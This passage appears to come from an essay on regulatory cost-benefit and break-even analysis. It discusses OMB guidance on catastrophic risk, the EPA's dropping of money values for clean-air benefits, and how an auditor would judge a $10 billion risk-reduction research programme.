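The circular covers only regulations, so it would not apply to a research programme. Phillips-Robins wanted OMB to add guidance on catastrophic risks that called for numerical estimates wherever possible, along with a written justification. The justification matters because multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss can support almost any conclusion. Phillips-Robins also wanted to stop agencies from ignoring a risk just because its probability falls below some arbitrary level.

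Agencies can also leave out benefits that they know how to value. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency argued that its figures had implied too much certainty. Break-even analysis would still be informative here. At $10 million a life, a rule that costs $1 billion has to save 100 lives to break even, and researchers can judge whether that is likely by comparing death records from cleaner and dirtier places.

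Agencies do break-even analysis before they issue a regulation, to decide whether it is worth having. Break-even and robust methods can likewise help an evaluator judge whether funding a programme was reasonable, but not whether the programme worked.

An auditor can later check whether the $10 billion research programme stayed within its budget and whether its funders had good reasons to expect a risk reduction of 3 in a million. That reduction would avert 1,000 American deaths in expectation. But 1,000 is only the number the programme needed to avert to be worth its cost, and reporting it as a measured result would be a mistake.
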